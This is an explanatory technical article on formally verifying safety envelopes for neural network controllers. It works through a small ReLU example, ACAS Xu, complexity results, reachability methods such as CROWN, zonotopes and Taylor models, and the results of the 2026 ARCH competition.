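# Formal verification of safety envelopes for neural network controllers

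## Neural network controllers and what it means to verify them

A neural network controller is a trained neural network that controls a physical system. At regular intervals it receives measurements of the system and outputs the next action, such as a turn rate for an aircraft or a dose for a patient. Formal verification uses mathematical proof, usually produced mostly by software, to show that a design meets a stated requirement in every case the requirement covers. For a neural network controller, the usual goal is a safety envelope, a bounded region of states within which the controlled system is proven to stay safe.

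### The plant and the loop

Control engineers call the physical system the plant, even when it is a pair of aircraft or a patient's bloodstream. The plant's state is the list of numbers needed to predict what it will do next. For two aircraft that might collide, the state is their relative position, headings and speeds. The controller turns the state into a control action, the action changes how the state develops, and the controller then reads the new state. Together, the plant and controller form a closed loop.

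A digital controller runs the loop in steps. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard arrangement, in which a sampler reads the state once per control period and a zero-order hold keeps the last action in force until the next one arrives. The length of the period depends on the plant. In the test problems for closed-loop verification tools in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), an adaptive cruise control picks a new acceleration every 0.1 seconds and an aircraft collision avoidance system gives new advice every second. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) studies an experimental network that doses the antibiotic vancomycin every 12 hours. Between readings, the plant keeps moving under an action chosen for an earlier state, so a rule that would be harmless if it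 reacted continuously can overshoot when it reacts once a second.

### A function made of linear pieces

The controllers in this field are mostly feedforward networks, in which numbers pass through a series of layers in one direction. Each node takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant, and applies a simple function to the result. The most common function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A ReLU node is active when it passes a positive number through unchanged and inactive when it outputs zero.

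If we know which nodes in a ReLU network are active for a given input, the network reduces to a single linear formula, because only weighted sums and constants remain. As the input changes, nodes switch on and off and a different formula applies. A ReLU network is thus a continuous function made of flat pieces joined at creases. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives the example of a three-node network, ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2), which computes exactly the larger of x1 and x2. Bollig then changes the weights to numbers like 0.33 and 1.13, and it is no longer clear what the network computes, as is the case with trained networks.

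A smaller network will serve as an example from here on. The plant has one state variable x, which the controller should keep near zero, and it follows the rule

x_next = 1.2x + u

where u is the control action. With no control (u = 0) the state grows by 20% a step: 1 becomes 1.2, then 1.44, and it has more than doubled after four steps. The controller is a network with two ReLU nodes:

u = ReLU(1 − x) − ReLU(−1 − x) − 1

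| x | ReLU(1 − x) | ReLU(−1 − x) | u | next state without control | next state with control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| −2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | −2.4 | −1.4 |

This function has three pieces. When x is below −1, both nodes are active and the formula reduces to u = 1. Between −1 and 1, only the first node is active, which gives u = −x. Above 1, neither is active and u = −1. The network therefore outputs −x clipped to the range −1 to 1, like a motor that pushes against any displacement but has limited strength.

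### Why anyone puts a network in the loop

ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, established the verification of neural network controllers as a subject. Every second, it advises the aircraft that carries it (the "ownship") to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or reports that the aircraft is clear of conflict. The original design looks up its advice in tables that take more than 2 gigabytes, too much for older aircraft computers. Clavière and colleagues recount that engineers trained 45 small networks to approximate the tables, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine ranges of the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude. The networks fit in about 3 megabytes.

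Speed is another reason to use a neural network controller. Model predictive control chooses each action by solving an optimisation problem over the predicted future, which can take longer than the control period allows. An engineer can run the optimiser in advance on many states and train a network to imitate its answers. In operation, a single pass through the network then replaces the optimisation. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2019) verified a network of this kind that flies a quadrotor around obstacles, as well as a network trained by reinforcement learning that drives an underpowered car up a hill. Reinforcement learning rewards actions that turn out well instead of giving the network a controller to imitate.

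All these methods leave open what the network itself should be checked against. The designer of ordinary software writes down what each component must do and checks the component against that description. For a trained network, the only full description of the intended behaviour is often the training data, which Clavière and colleagues point out specify the behaviour only at isolated points. The designer can still state a precise requirement on the plant, such as that the aircraft must not collide.

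### Testing and proof

Simulation, the obvious way to check such a requirement, leaves some inputs untested. Developers evaluated ACAS Xu on 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) judged that number insufficient in *Reluplex* because no finite set of runs can cover the networks' continuous range of inputs.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, measured how much can be missed in those gaps. They favoured the system by assuming perfect sensors, instant compliance with every advisory, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Working backwards from collision states, their algorithm still found encounters that end in a near mid-air collision, usually within a minute. They then searched for such encounters with a hundred batches of 1.5 million random simulations. With both aircraft at the same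 altitude, a batch found 17.07 collisions on average. When the aircraft started at different altitudes and converged, the average was 0.07, so at least 93 of the hundred batches found none. The fastest ownship in those collisions flew at 343 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision at 964.

Simulation exposed the fault in the easier setting. In the harder one, a tester limited to 1.5 million runs would very probably have reported no faults in an unsafe system.

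### Open-loop and closed-loop verification

A valid proof can establish the wrong property. Ivanov and colleagues describe two candidate problems. Open-loop verification checks whether the network's output satisfies a given condition for every input in a given set. Closed-loop verification checks whether the state of the plant, under the network's control, satisfies a given condition at all later times from every initial state in a given set. The closed-loop problem requires much more information. *Closing the Loop* (2026) defines it for discrete-time systems, and the definition has to specify the plant's equations, the disturbances that may act on the plant, the length of a step, the number of steps, and which states count as unsafe at each step.

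The running example shows why the first kind of result does not imply the second. Whenever x is 1 or more, the network outputs −1, the strongest push towards zero it can give. This open-loop property has a one-line proof, since both ReLU terms vanish, but it does not guarantee safety. From x = 2 the state goes to 1.4, 0.68 and 0.136, but from x = 6 it goes to 6.2, 6.44 and 6.73 and keeps growing, even though the network outputs −1 at every step. At x = 6 the plant adds 1.2 per step, and the controller can subtract only 1.

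The same thing happened with ACAS Xu on a larger scale. Katz and colleagues proved that none of the 42 networks they checked for this property ever reports clear of conflict when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. But that proof covers only single advisories, and Bak and Tran found collisions in the closed loop. In one of them, the ownship is already moving away from the intruder's path when the system orders a turn that takes it back.

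Open-loop results can help establish safety, but they need a second proof about the plant. In the vancomycin study, Sirman and colleagues check that, from any safe current concentration of the drug, the current level plus the peak added by the network's chosen dose stays under the toxic limit. This is an ordinary input-output property, which a network verifier can handle. A separate proof, checked by a proof assistant, shows that any controller with this property keeps the modelled patient under the limit for any number of doses, provided that each dose has peaked before the next is given. The argument covers the whole loop, but only for a simple model that treats the body as a single well-mixed volume.

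### What a verifier's answer is worth

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if it always determines whether the property holds, given enough time. Safety depends on soundness rather than completeness, and the scoring at the field's annual open-loop competition reflects this. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that each task consists of a network, a condition on its inputs, a condition on its outputs and a time limit. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150.

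Many verifiers give up completeness for speed by over-approximating, which means computing a set that contains every possible outcome and perhaps some impossible ones. Take the running example with x anywhere between 0 and 1. The true next state is 1.2x − x = 0.2x, so it lies between 0 and 0.2. A cruder calculation bounds the two terms separately. Since 1.2x lies between 0 and 1.2 and u lies between −1 and 0, it puts the next state between −1 and 1.2. That range is far too wide because it allows for combinations that never occur, such as x = 0 with u = −1. It is enough to prove that the next state stays below 1.5, but not that the next state is never negative, which is also true. A verifier that worked like this would be sound but not complete, and when it failed to find a proof, the user would not know whether the system violated the property or the approximation was too loose.

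### Why exact answers are expensive

Exactness has a price that no clever programming is likely to remove. The basic question is whether any permitted input to a ReLU network produces an output in some forbidden set, where linear inequalities describe both sets. This problem is NP-complete. A problem belongs to the class NP if, given a suitable hint, one can confirm a "yes" answer in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. It is NP-complete if, in addition, a fast method for it would yield a fast method for everything else in NP. Nobody has found one. (Strictly, it is the search for a counterexample that is NP-complete. Proving that there is none is the mirror image of that search, and an exact verifier has to be able to do both.)

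Katz and colleagues first stated the result, but their argument had flaws, which Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*. The hint is a list of which ReLU nodes are active and which are not. Given this list, the network is a single linear formula, and linear programming solves the problem in polynomial time. Without it, there are 2^n combinations to consider for n nodes, or about 2 × 10^90 for each ACAS Xu network, which has 300 nodes.

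For the other half of the proof, Sälzer and Lange translate 3SAT, an NP-complete problem, into networks. 3SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause of a logical formula, where a clause is something like "A or B or not C". Each logical variable becomes a network input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Since inputs can be any real number, the translation uses the expression ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which equals zero only when x is 0 or 1, to exclude other values. (The corresponding expression in *Reluplex* also allowed other values.) A clause becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c), where a, b and c are its three terms. This equals 1 if at least one of them is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up the clauses, so with every input at 0 or 1, its output can reach the number of clauses exactly when the formula has a solution. A fast exact verifier would therefore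 solve 3SAT fast. Verification remains this hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

This is the worst case, and many combinations of active and inactive nodes never arise. In the running example, only three of the four combinations occur, because the second node is active only below −1, where the first is active too. Katz and colleagues found that guessing the status of about a tenth of the nodes often determined the rest. Their proofs about the intruder straight ahead took 52,080 such guesses and just under eight hours across 42 networks.

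Closing the loop makes the general problem harder still. If the plant is also piecewise linear and the number of steps is fixed, copies of the network and the plant can be chained into one long network. The question is then the same as before, but with the number of ReLU nodes multiplied by the number of steps. Without a limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can answer correctly in every case. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, prove this by building a ReLU network that carries out one step of a simple computer program each time it runs. The plant only returns the network's output as the next state. The loop reaches a certain state exactly when the program halts, and whether the program halts is undecidable. A network with three inputs and three outputs is enough for the proof. The theorem rules out a universal method, but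 properties of particular systems can still be proved over unlimited time, as has been done for the vancomycin controller.

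## What a safety envelope is

A safety envelope is a set of states from which the closed loop has been proven to stay safe for a stated time, under stated assumptions. The set of all states in which no accident has happened yet is not a safety envelope, because some of those states may still lead to an accident. Engineers also use "envelope" for several weaker or different concepts.

### States that are already lost

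Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a wall and can brake at no more than 6 m/s². Stopping from speed v at a constant braking rate B takes a distance of v²/(2B), which here is 20²/12 = 33.3 m. If the car is still travelling at 20 m/s when it is 30 m from the wall, it has not yet crashed but can no longer avoid crashing. Even with full braking from there, it hits the wall at √(20² − 2 × 6 × 30), or about 6.3 m/s.

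Whether the car can stop in time depends on its spare distance, s = d − v²/12, where d is the distance to the wall and v²/12 is the stopping distance under full braking from speed v. Under full braking, d and v²/12 both fall at a rate of v, so s stays constant. A car with s = −3.3 m keeps that deficit until it hits the wall, while a car that starts braking at 40 m has s = 6.7 m and stops 6.7 m short of the wall. Gentler braking reduces s. A controller can therefore still stop the car before the wall if s is positive, but not if s is negative.

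*The region of inevitable collision* (LaValle, 2020) defines lost states in general: a state is lost if the system will eventually collide whatever actions it takes. The region of lost states grows with the square of the speed, so at 40 m/s the same car needs 133 m to stop. The region can also extend far back from the obstacle. In one of LaValle's examples, a small aircraft flies into a network of caves where no manoeuvre can prevent a crash. Every state inside the caves is lost, and so is every state outside from which the aircraft can no longer avoid the entrance. *Inevitable collision states* applies the idea to robots that see only part of their surroundings. Such a robot has to avoid any state in which an unexpected obstacle just beyond its sensor range would make a collision unavoidable.

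### Flight envelopes and viability

The term "envelope" comes from aviation. An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, altitudes and load factors (lift divided by weight) at which it can fly. During a test programme, the term often means only the part of that range that pilots have already flown. A flight envelope has the same weakness as the set of collision-free states, because an aircraft can be within all its limits and already be unable to avoid exceeding one.

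*Probabilistic Flight Envelope Estimation with Application to Unstable Overactuated Aircraft* (2020) gives a definition that takes motion into account. It uses trim states, in which the aircraft can fly steadily indefinitely. A state belongs to the envelope if the aircraft can reach it from a trim state within a fixed time limit and can also return from it to a trim state within that limit.

Viability theory, which dates from 1976, is the mathematical study of systems that must stay within constraints. Its main object is the viability kernel, the largest set of acceptable states from which some choice of actions keeps the system acceptable forever. For the car, this is the set where s is positive. *Towards safe and optimal flight* (2026) estimates the kernel for a multirotor drone. Because the drone's equations are nonlinear, the method computes a smaller set inside the kernel, made up of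 states from which the drone can return to an equilibrium. The estimate has to be too small rather than too large, even though this excludes some safe states, because an estimate that is too large includes states from which the system cannot avoid eventually violating a constraint.

A viability kernel describes what the best possible controller could do, whereas a trained network's output is already fixed in every state. If a network never brakes harder than 3 m/s², the car needs 66.7 m to stop from 20 m/s. It will therefore hit an obstacle 40 m away, although a controller that braked harder could stop in time. The envelope of a particular network lies inside the kernel and is often much smaller.

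### The definitions compared

The running example is simple enough to work out each kind of set exactly. Suppose an accident occurs when x goes above 10 or below −10. When x is above 1, the network outputs −1, so the next state is 1.2x − 1, which is smaller than x only if x is below 5. The case for negative x is symmetric. The table assumes no disturbance acts on the plant.

| Object | What has to hold | In the running example |
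|---|---|---|
| States without an accident | The present state is not an accident | −10 to 10 |
| Invariant set | For every state in the set and every allowed disturbance, the next state is in the set | −5 to 5 |
| Region of attraction | From every state in the set, the system settles at its target as time goes on | −5 to 5, without the endpoints |
| Finite-time safe set | For every starting state in the set, every allowed disturbance and every step up to a fixed number, there is no accident | −6.16 to 6.16 for 8 steps |
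| Control envelope | For every state in a region, at least one action is permitted, and every permitted action keeps the state in the region | At x = 4, any u from −1 to 0.2 |
| Operating domain | The designer intends the controller to work there | Whatever the designer declares, say −8 to 8 |

The condition for an invariant set is about a single step, but it keeps the state in the set for all time because it applies again at each new state. Invariance alone does not imply safety, since the set of all states is also invariant. An invariant set is an envelope only if it contains no accidents. A set of safe starting states need not be invariant. In the example, the system stays safe forever from any state between 1 and 2, but it leaves that interval as the state approaches zero.

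A region of attraction also requires the system to settle at its target. The state x = 5 is in the invariant set but not in the region of attraction, since 1.2 × 5 − 1 = 5 and the state never moves. However, a system that settles may still be unsafe along the way. If a model omits terrain, an aircraft in it can pass through a hillside and still settle at its target altitude.

*Safe and Robust Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Systems* (Serry, Fitzsimmons and Liu, 2026) combines the two requirements. For every possible sequence of disturbances, the state must stay in the safe set at every step, and its distance from a target set must shrink to zero. The target is a set rather than a point because a continuing disturbance stops the system from coming to rest. If each step of the running example can add a disturbance of up to 0.2 in either direction, a state that starts strictly between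 −4 and 4 is guaranteed to settle into the interval from −0.25 to 0.25, but no closer to 0. The paper also distinguishes the full domain of attraction, which is usually unknown, from a region of attraction, which is any invariant part of the domain that contains the target. Proofs establish a region of attraction, usually with certificate functions such as Lyapunov and barrier functions.

A state that is safe for a fixed number of steps can still become unsafe later. From x = 6, the state after n steps is 5 + 1.2^n, which is 9.3 after eight steps and 10.16 after nine, so x = 6 belongs to the eight-step safe set but becomes unsafe at the ninth step. The horizons in published problems can be short. In one benchmark in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), a cart has to stay in a safe region for 20 steps of 0.1 seconds, or two seconds in all. Part of the reason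 is that approximation errors build up from step to step, which, as Sirman and colleagues note, prevents tools that work forward step by step from verifying safety over unlimited time. A fixed horizon suits a task that ends, such as a single encounter between two aircraft. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, object that an adaptive cruise control has to be safe however long the trip is.

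### Rules for actions and declared conditions

A control envelope is a rule about actions. *CESAR* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a family of safe controllers and gives the example of a train that must not pass a certain point on the track. The rule consists of a region of states and a test for each action. For the train, the region is defined by the condition already derived for the car, that the remaining distance must exceed v²/(2B). The tests determine whether the train may accelerate or has to brake. They must allow at least one action in every state of the region, since a rule that forbade every action would never permit an unsafe one but would be useless.

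In the running example, a control envelope for the region from −5 to 5 permits any u between −1 and 1 that keeps 1.2x + u in the region. At x = 2 it permits anything the motor can do, including a push in the wrong direction. At x = 5 it permits only u = −1. The network obeys this rule, and so do many other controllers. The approach is attractive because a network can choose among the permitted actions for comfort or fuel economy without changing the safety argument.

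An operating domain is the designer's statement of the conditions in which the system should work, and regulators use it to decide what evidence to ask for. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, point out that carmakers call the conditions for a whole vehicle its operational design domain. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency uses "operational domain" for the whole system and "operational design domain" for the more detailed conditions on the machine-learning component. Neither term implies that anyone has proved the system safe throughout the domain. If the designer of the running example declares −8 to 8, the system fails in more than a third of its operating domain.

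### Why a robustness ball is not an envelope

Proofs about neural networks often establish local robustness, which means that the output stays the same or nearly the same for every input within some radius of a given input. These inputs form a ball. The ball is not a safety envelope, but it is easy to mistake for one because the proof covers a whole region.

The network in the running example outputs −1 for every input from 1 to 11, so it is perfectly robust around x = 6, but the system still diverges if it starts there. The loop is safest around x = 0, where the output changes at its maximum rate. Robustness measures only how much the output varies, so it doesn't establish that the output is strong enough to keep the plant safe.

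Even if the controller chose the right action at every state in a ball, the next state could fall outside the ball. For example, the ball of radius 0.1 around x = 2 contains only safe states, but one step later the state is between 1.28 and 1.52, where the proof about the ball no longer applies.

### What an envelope belongs to

The limit of 5 in the running example looks like a property of the network. It is the point at which the network's strongest push, 1, equals the plant's growth per step, 0.2x, so it depends on both. It also depends on the disturbance and on how long the system has to stay safe. Changing one item at a time moves the limit:

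| Change | Largest set of safe starting states |
|---|---|
| None | −5 to 5 |
| Disturbance of up to 0.2 per step | −4 to 4 |
| Plant grows by 30% per step instead of 20% | −3.33 to 3.33 |
| Network's output halved | −2.5 to 2.5 |
| Safety for 8 steps only | −6.16 to 6.16 |

This is why *Closing the Loop* includes all of these items in its closed-loop definition, and why a proof for one combination does not apply to another. In one of the FABRIC benchmarks, the allowed disturbance is 0.0001 on one of four state variables, for 50 steps of 0.2 seconds. A proof for that case would not cover a disturbance of 0.001, or anything after the first 10 seconds.

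### Large, small and empty envelopes

A larger envelope lets the controller work in more situations. Outside the envelope there is no proof of safety, so a system that relies on the proof has to switch to a fallback. Kabra and colleagues therefore rank control envelopes first by the region of states they cover, and compare how permissive their action rules are only when the regions are equal.

Larger envelopes are harder to prove, partly because the margin shrinks towards the edge. In the running example, the state moves towards zero by 0.6 in one step from x = 2, by 0.2 from x = 4 and by 0.02 from x = 4.9. A verifier whose over-approximation places the next state up to 0.1 too far out can prove that the interval from −4.5 to 4.5 is invariant, but no larger interval. Approximations also tend to loosen as the region grows. *Stabilization of Nonlinear Systems with State-Dependent Representation*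 (2025) describes this trade-off for a method that replaces the plant's equations with bounds valid within a chosen radius. A smaller radius gives tighter bounds but restricts where the method can prove attraction.

Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, measured how much the proved region depends on such choices. They trained controllers to balance a pendulum upright and verified a condition on a square of angles and angular speeds with an area of 576. The proved region of attraction is smaller than the square, because a state near the edge may leave the square on the next step. Its area averaged 40 with an ordinary ReLU network as the certificate function and 132 with a network designed to keep its level curves rounder. They then enlarged the square ring by ring until verification failed, without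 retraining, and the averages rose to 194 and 821. The first averages therefore reflected the chosen square more than the controllers' abilities. The later ones may still be too low, since a failed check does not show that the pendulum falls.

The differences can be far greater. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) trained controllers to maximise the volume of the proved region, and obtained regions 5 to 150,000 times larger than earlier methods did. Each method trains its own controller, so some of the gain may come from better control rather than better proofs. The word "verified" applied to all of these regions, regardless of size.

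The empty set is invariant, because a condition on every state in a set holds automatically when the set has no states. In the running example without disturbance, the set containing only x = 0 is also invariant. But the empty set contains no starting state, and the slightest push moves the system out of the single-point set. Including a disturbance in the definition rules out the single point, though not the empty set.

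Sometimes the empty set is the correct answer. If the disturbance in the running example can reach 0.9, the state can go from 0 to 0.9, then 1.08, then 1.2, and keep growing. No starting state is safe forever, so the designer needs a stronger motor. A verifier with loose bounds can also return an empty set for a safe system, and the designer then needs a better proof.

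## Computing the states a controller can reach in a fixed time

Reachability analysis proves safety over a limited time by over-approximating the set of states the closed loop can reach and checking whether that set overlaps the unsafe states. If there is no overlap before the time limit, the system is safe for that long from every starting state considered. An overlap is inconclusive because the over-approximation may include states the system cannot reach.

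### One cycle of the loop

The computation steps through the closed loop using sets of states instead of single states. It begins with a set containing all possible states at a sampling time. A network verifier bounds the actions the network can output for states in that set. A differential equation solver then encloses the plant's motion under those actions until the next sample. The enclosure at the end of the period becomes the starting set for the next cycle.

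The solver has to enclose the states between samples as well as those at each sample. In the version of ACAS Xu that Clavière and colleagues analysed, the aircraft fly at 700 and 600 feet per second and collide if they come within 500 feet of each other. Flying head-on, they close 1,300 feet between one advisory and the next, so they can cross the 1,000-foot-wide collision circle without being inside it at either sample. Clavière and colleagues criticise an earlier analysis of the system for checking only separate instants. Their procedure divides each second into ten steps and encloses the motion during each step in a box, which is a range for every state variable.

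In ACAS Xu, a single box of states can lead to several of the five advisories. The procedure follows each advisory separately, so the number of boxes could grow fivefold every second. To prevent this, it merges the two closest boxes that share an advisory, and repeats until at most five boxes remain. A merged box contains both original boxes and the space between them, so the result is still sound but looser.

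### Bounding the network's output

The simplest form of bound propagation is interval arithmetic, which passes a lower and an upper limit through each layer. In the running example, if x lies between −4 and 4, then 1 − x lies between −3 and 5, so the first ReLU node outputs between 0 and 5. By the same reasoning, the second outputs between 0 and 3. The network subtracts the second output from the first and then subtracts 1, which puts u between −4 and 4. The true range is −1 to 1. The upper limit is too high because the interval calculation pairs the first node's largest output, 5, with the second node's smallest, 0, although the first node outputs 5 only at x = −4, where the second outputs 3.

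The same error occurs where the network's output is constant. For x between −4 and −1, interval arithmetic gives a range of −2 to 4 for u. Keeping the formulas in x instead of their numerical ranges avoids the error, because the x terms in (1 − x) − (−1 − x) − 1 cancel and leave 1.

Over a wider range, a node may be active for some states and inactive for others, so no single linear formula is exact. Linear bound propagation instead encloses the node between two straight lines. If the node's input z ranges from a negative number l to a positive number h, the upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph and equals h(z − l)/(h − l). The lower line is αz, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. CROWN, the best-known method of this kind, starts at the output and substitutes these lines backwards, layer by layer, until only the network's inputs remain. At each node it uses the upper or lower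 line, depending on the sign of the weight that multiplies the node's output. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, compare the amount of computation to that of one gradient calculation in training.

For x between −4 and 4, the first node's upper line is 0.625(4 − x) and the second's is 0.375(4 − x). Taking α = 1 for the first node and α = 0 for the second gives

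−1.5 − 0.625x ≤ u ≤ 1.5 − 0.625x

For u alone, these linear bounds are no better than the interval result, since the upper bound reaches 4 at x = −4 and the lower bound reaches −4 at x = 4. They are better for the next state, which the plant's equation gives by adding 1.2x to u. The next state then lies between 0.575x − 1.5 and 0.575x + 1.5, so its range is −3.8 to 3.8, which is exact. Interval arithmetic adds the range of 1.2x, −4.8 to 4.8, to the range of u, −4 to 4, and gets −8.8 to 8.8. The linear bounds preserve the relation between x and u, in which the network pushes the state down when x is high, and a closed-loop proof depends on that relation.

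### Representing sets of states

A box cannot represent a relation between variables, so most closed-loop tools use richer shapes. A zonotope consists of a centre plus a number of fixed directions, each multiplied by a coefficient between −1 and 1. In the earlier example, x was between 0 and 1, and separate intervals gave −1 to 1.2 for the next state. As a zonotope, x = 0.5 + 0.5a, with a between −1 and 1. The network's output is u = −0.5 − 0.5a with the same a, so the next state is 1.2x + u = 0.1 + 0.1a, which gives the exact range of 0 to 0.2.

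A star set also allows linear inequalities on the coefficients, so it can represent a set cut by a plane. Tran, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control*, use this to pass sets through a ReLU network without error. Wherever a node switches on or off within a set, their algorithm cuts the set in two and applies a separate linear formula to each part. The number of sets grows as a result. In the running example, the range from −4 to 4 becomes three sets after one step, five after two and seven after three. For a braking controller over 50 steps, the exact method took 831 seconds. A version that replaced the sets with one enclosing box after every step took 104 seconds, with almost no error for the first 45 steps.

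Taylor models bound the plant's motion between samples, which is usually curved. A Taylor model is a polynomial in the starting state and the time, plus an interval that bounds the polynomial's error. Suppose the plant follows x′ = −x for 0.1 seconds from a starting state x₀ between 0.9 and 1.1. The tool can use the polynomial x₀(1 − t + t²/2) and try an error interval of, say, ±0.001. It substitutes the polynomial plus this interval into the integral form of the equation, which gives a new error interval from −0.00028 to 0.0001. Because the new interval lies inside the trial one, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that the true motion stays within the polynomial plus the new interval. Otherwise, the tool would have tried a larger interval. At the end of the period, the state is 0.905x₀ plus a tiny interval, still written in terms of the starting state.

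### How errors accumulate

A computed reachable set can grow because of error or because the reachable states really do spread out. If the running example starts from states between 3.5 and 4, the network outputs −1 throughout and the next three sets are 3.2 to 3.8, 2.84 to 3.56 and 2.408 to 3.272. The set moves towards zero while its width grows from 0.5 to 0.864. This growth is real, because the network applies the same push to every state in the set and the plant multiplies the distance between any two states by 1.2 at each step. Once all the states are within 1 of zero, the network pushes harder on those farther from zero, and the set shrinks to a fifth of its width at each step.

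Interval arithmetic is exact for the first six steps of this run and then fails:

| Step | True reachable set | Interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.52 to 2.01 | 0.52 to 2.01 |
| 7 | 0.10 to 1.42 | −0.37 to 1.90 |
| 8 | 0.02 to 0.70 | −1.45 to 2.65 |
| 9 | 0.00 to 0.14 | −3.19 to 4.63 |
| 10 | 0.00 to 0.03 | −7.02 to 8.74 |
| 11 | 0.00 to 0.01 | −15.44 to 17.51 |

At step 6 the set extends across x = 1, where the first node switches on. From then on the calculation leaves out the relation between x and u, and each error enlarges the starting set of the next step. By step 11 it can no longer rule out an accident beyond 10, although every true state is within 0.01 of zero. Linear bounds give the true set at every step if the slope α is 1 for the first node. With α = 0, step 7 would again start at −0.37. Because the bounds depend on α, the α-CROWN method searches for good slopes with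 the gradient techniques used to train networks.

With several state variables, boxes introduce another error, called wrapping. If the plant's motion turns a unit square by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it has twice the area. Turning that box another 45 degrees and enclosing it in a new upright box doubles the area again, though the true set has not grown. *Closing the Loop* presents CLIPPER, a tool that has this weakness because it reports its sets as boxes. On a benchmark where a wheeled vehicle turns as it drives, CLIPPER took 79 seconds and CORA, a tool whose zonotopes can turn with the motion, took 13. CLIPPER reduces this error by carrying linear bounds back through many steps to the starting state, which preserves the relations between variables and between times. This is slower than boxing the set after every step, so CLIPPER does it only where the faster method fails.

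### Splitting the starting set

All these errors shrink with the size of the set, so a tool can reduce them by cutting the starting set into pieces, analysing each one and taking the union of the results. For the running example with starting states from −4 to 4, interval arithmetic without splitting puts the next state between −8.8 and 8.8. With eight pieces of width 1 the result is −4.8 to 3.8, and with eighty pieces it is −3.9 to 3.8, close to the exact range of −3.8 to 3.8.

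The amount of computation rises steeply with the number of state variables. Halving the range of each of 12 variables produces 4,096 pieces, and cutting each range into ten produces a trillion. Tools therefore select which variables to cut. In a rule described by Li and colleagues, the tool multiplies each variable's coefficient in the linear bound by the width of its range, then cuts the variable with the largest product. A graphics processor (GPU) can bound tens of thousands of pieces at once. CLIPPER can also cut the sets at later steps, an option that doesn't exist when the network is verified alone. With a limit of 96 pieces on two benchmarks, this made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than cutting only the starting set.

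Tighter bounds on each piece also reduce the number of pieces needed. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) adds curvature information to the linear bounds. This substantially cut the number of pieces in a test where a network steers past two spherical obstacles over ten steps of 0.1 seconds.

### What the tools could prove in 2026

The ARCH competition runs closed-loop tools on shared benchmarks and identical hardware. Sasaki and colleagues report that four tools attempted 12 benchmarks in 2026. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, whose coefficients can multiply one another to form curved sets. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach both enclose the plant's motion with Taylor models, but CROWN-Reach bounds the network with CROWN and JuliaReach bounds it with zonotopes. The fourth tool, immrax, uses interval methods and treats the network as reacting continuously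 instead of once per sample, which changes the verdict on some benchmarks. The table gives results for the other three tools, with a dash where no result was reported.

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control, 5 s | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Quadrotor, 5 s | 33 s | 3,466 s | not proved |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller, 1 s | not proved | 67 s | 825 s |
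| Navigation, standard controller, 6 s | 412 s | 135 s | not proved |
| Navigation, robust controller, 6 s | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Spacecraft docking, 40 s | not proved | – | not proved |

No tool is best on every problem. CORA proved the quadrotor property about a hundred times faster than CROWN-Reach, but failed to prove the double pendulum property, which CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach both proved. The quadrotor has 12 state variables, of which six, the positions and velocities, start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4. CROWN-Reach had to split this set of starting states into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach succeeded only when those six variables started between −0.004 and 0.004, a set with a trillionth of the volume. Simulations suggested that the controller was correct on the full set, so the limit came from the precision of the analysis.

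No tool could verify the spacecraft docking benchmark, and none had the year before. The plant is linear and the network has two hidden layers, but the requirement is a nonlinear speed limit that tightens as the spacecraft approaches its target. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failure to this nonlinear requirement. The starting set also leaves very little margin, because the fastest permitted start has a speed of 0.396 and the limit at the nearest starting position is 0.403. JuliaReach proved the property after halving the range of starting velocities, which lowers the top starting speed to 0.198.

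The navigation benchmark compares two controllers for a robot that must pass an obstacle and reach a goal. The first was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the second with a method that updates the weights on whole sets of nearby states instead of single points. CORA needed 412 seconds and repeated splitting for the first controller, and 2.3 seconds for the second. CROWN-Reach cut the starting set into 640 pieces for the first and 25 for the second. A designer who wants a proof may therefore gain more from changing the training than the verifier.

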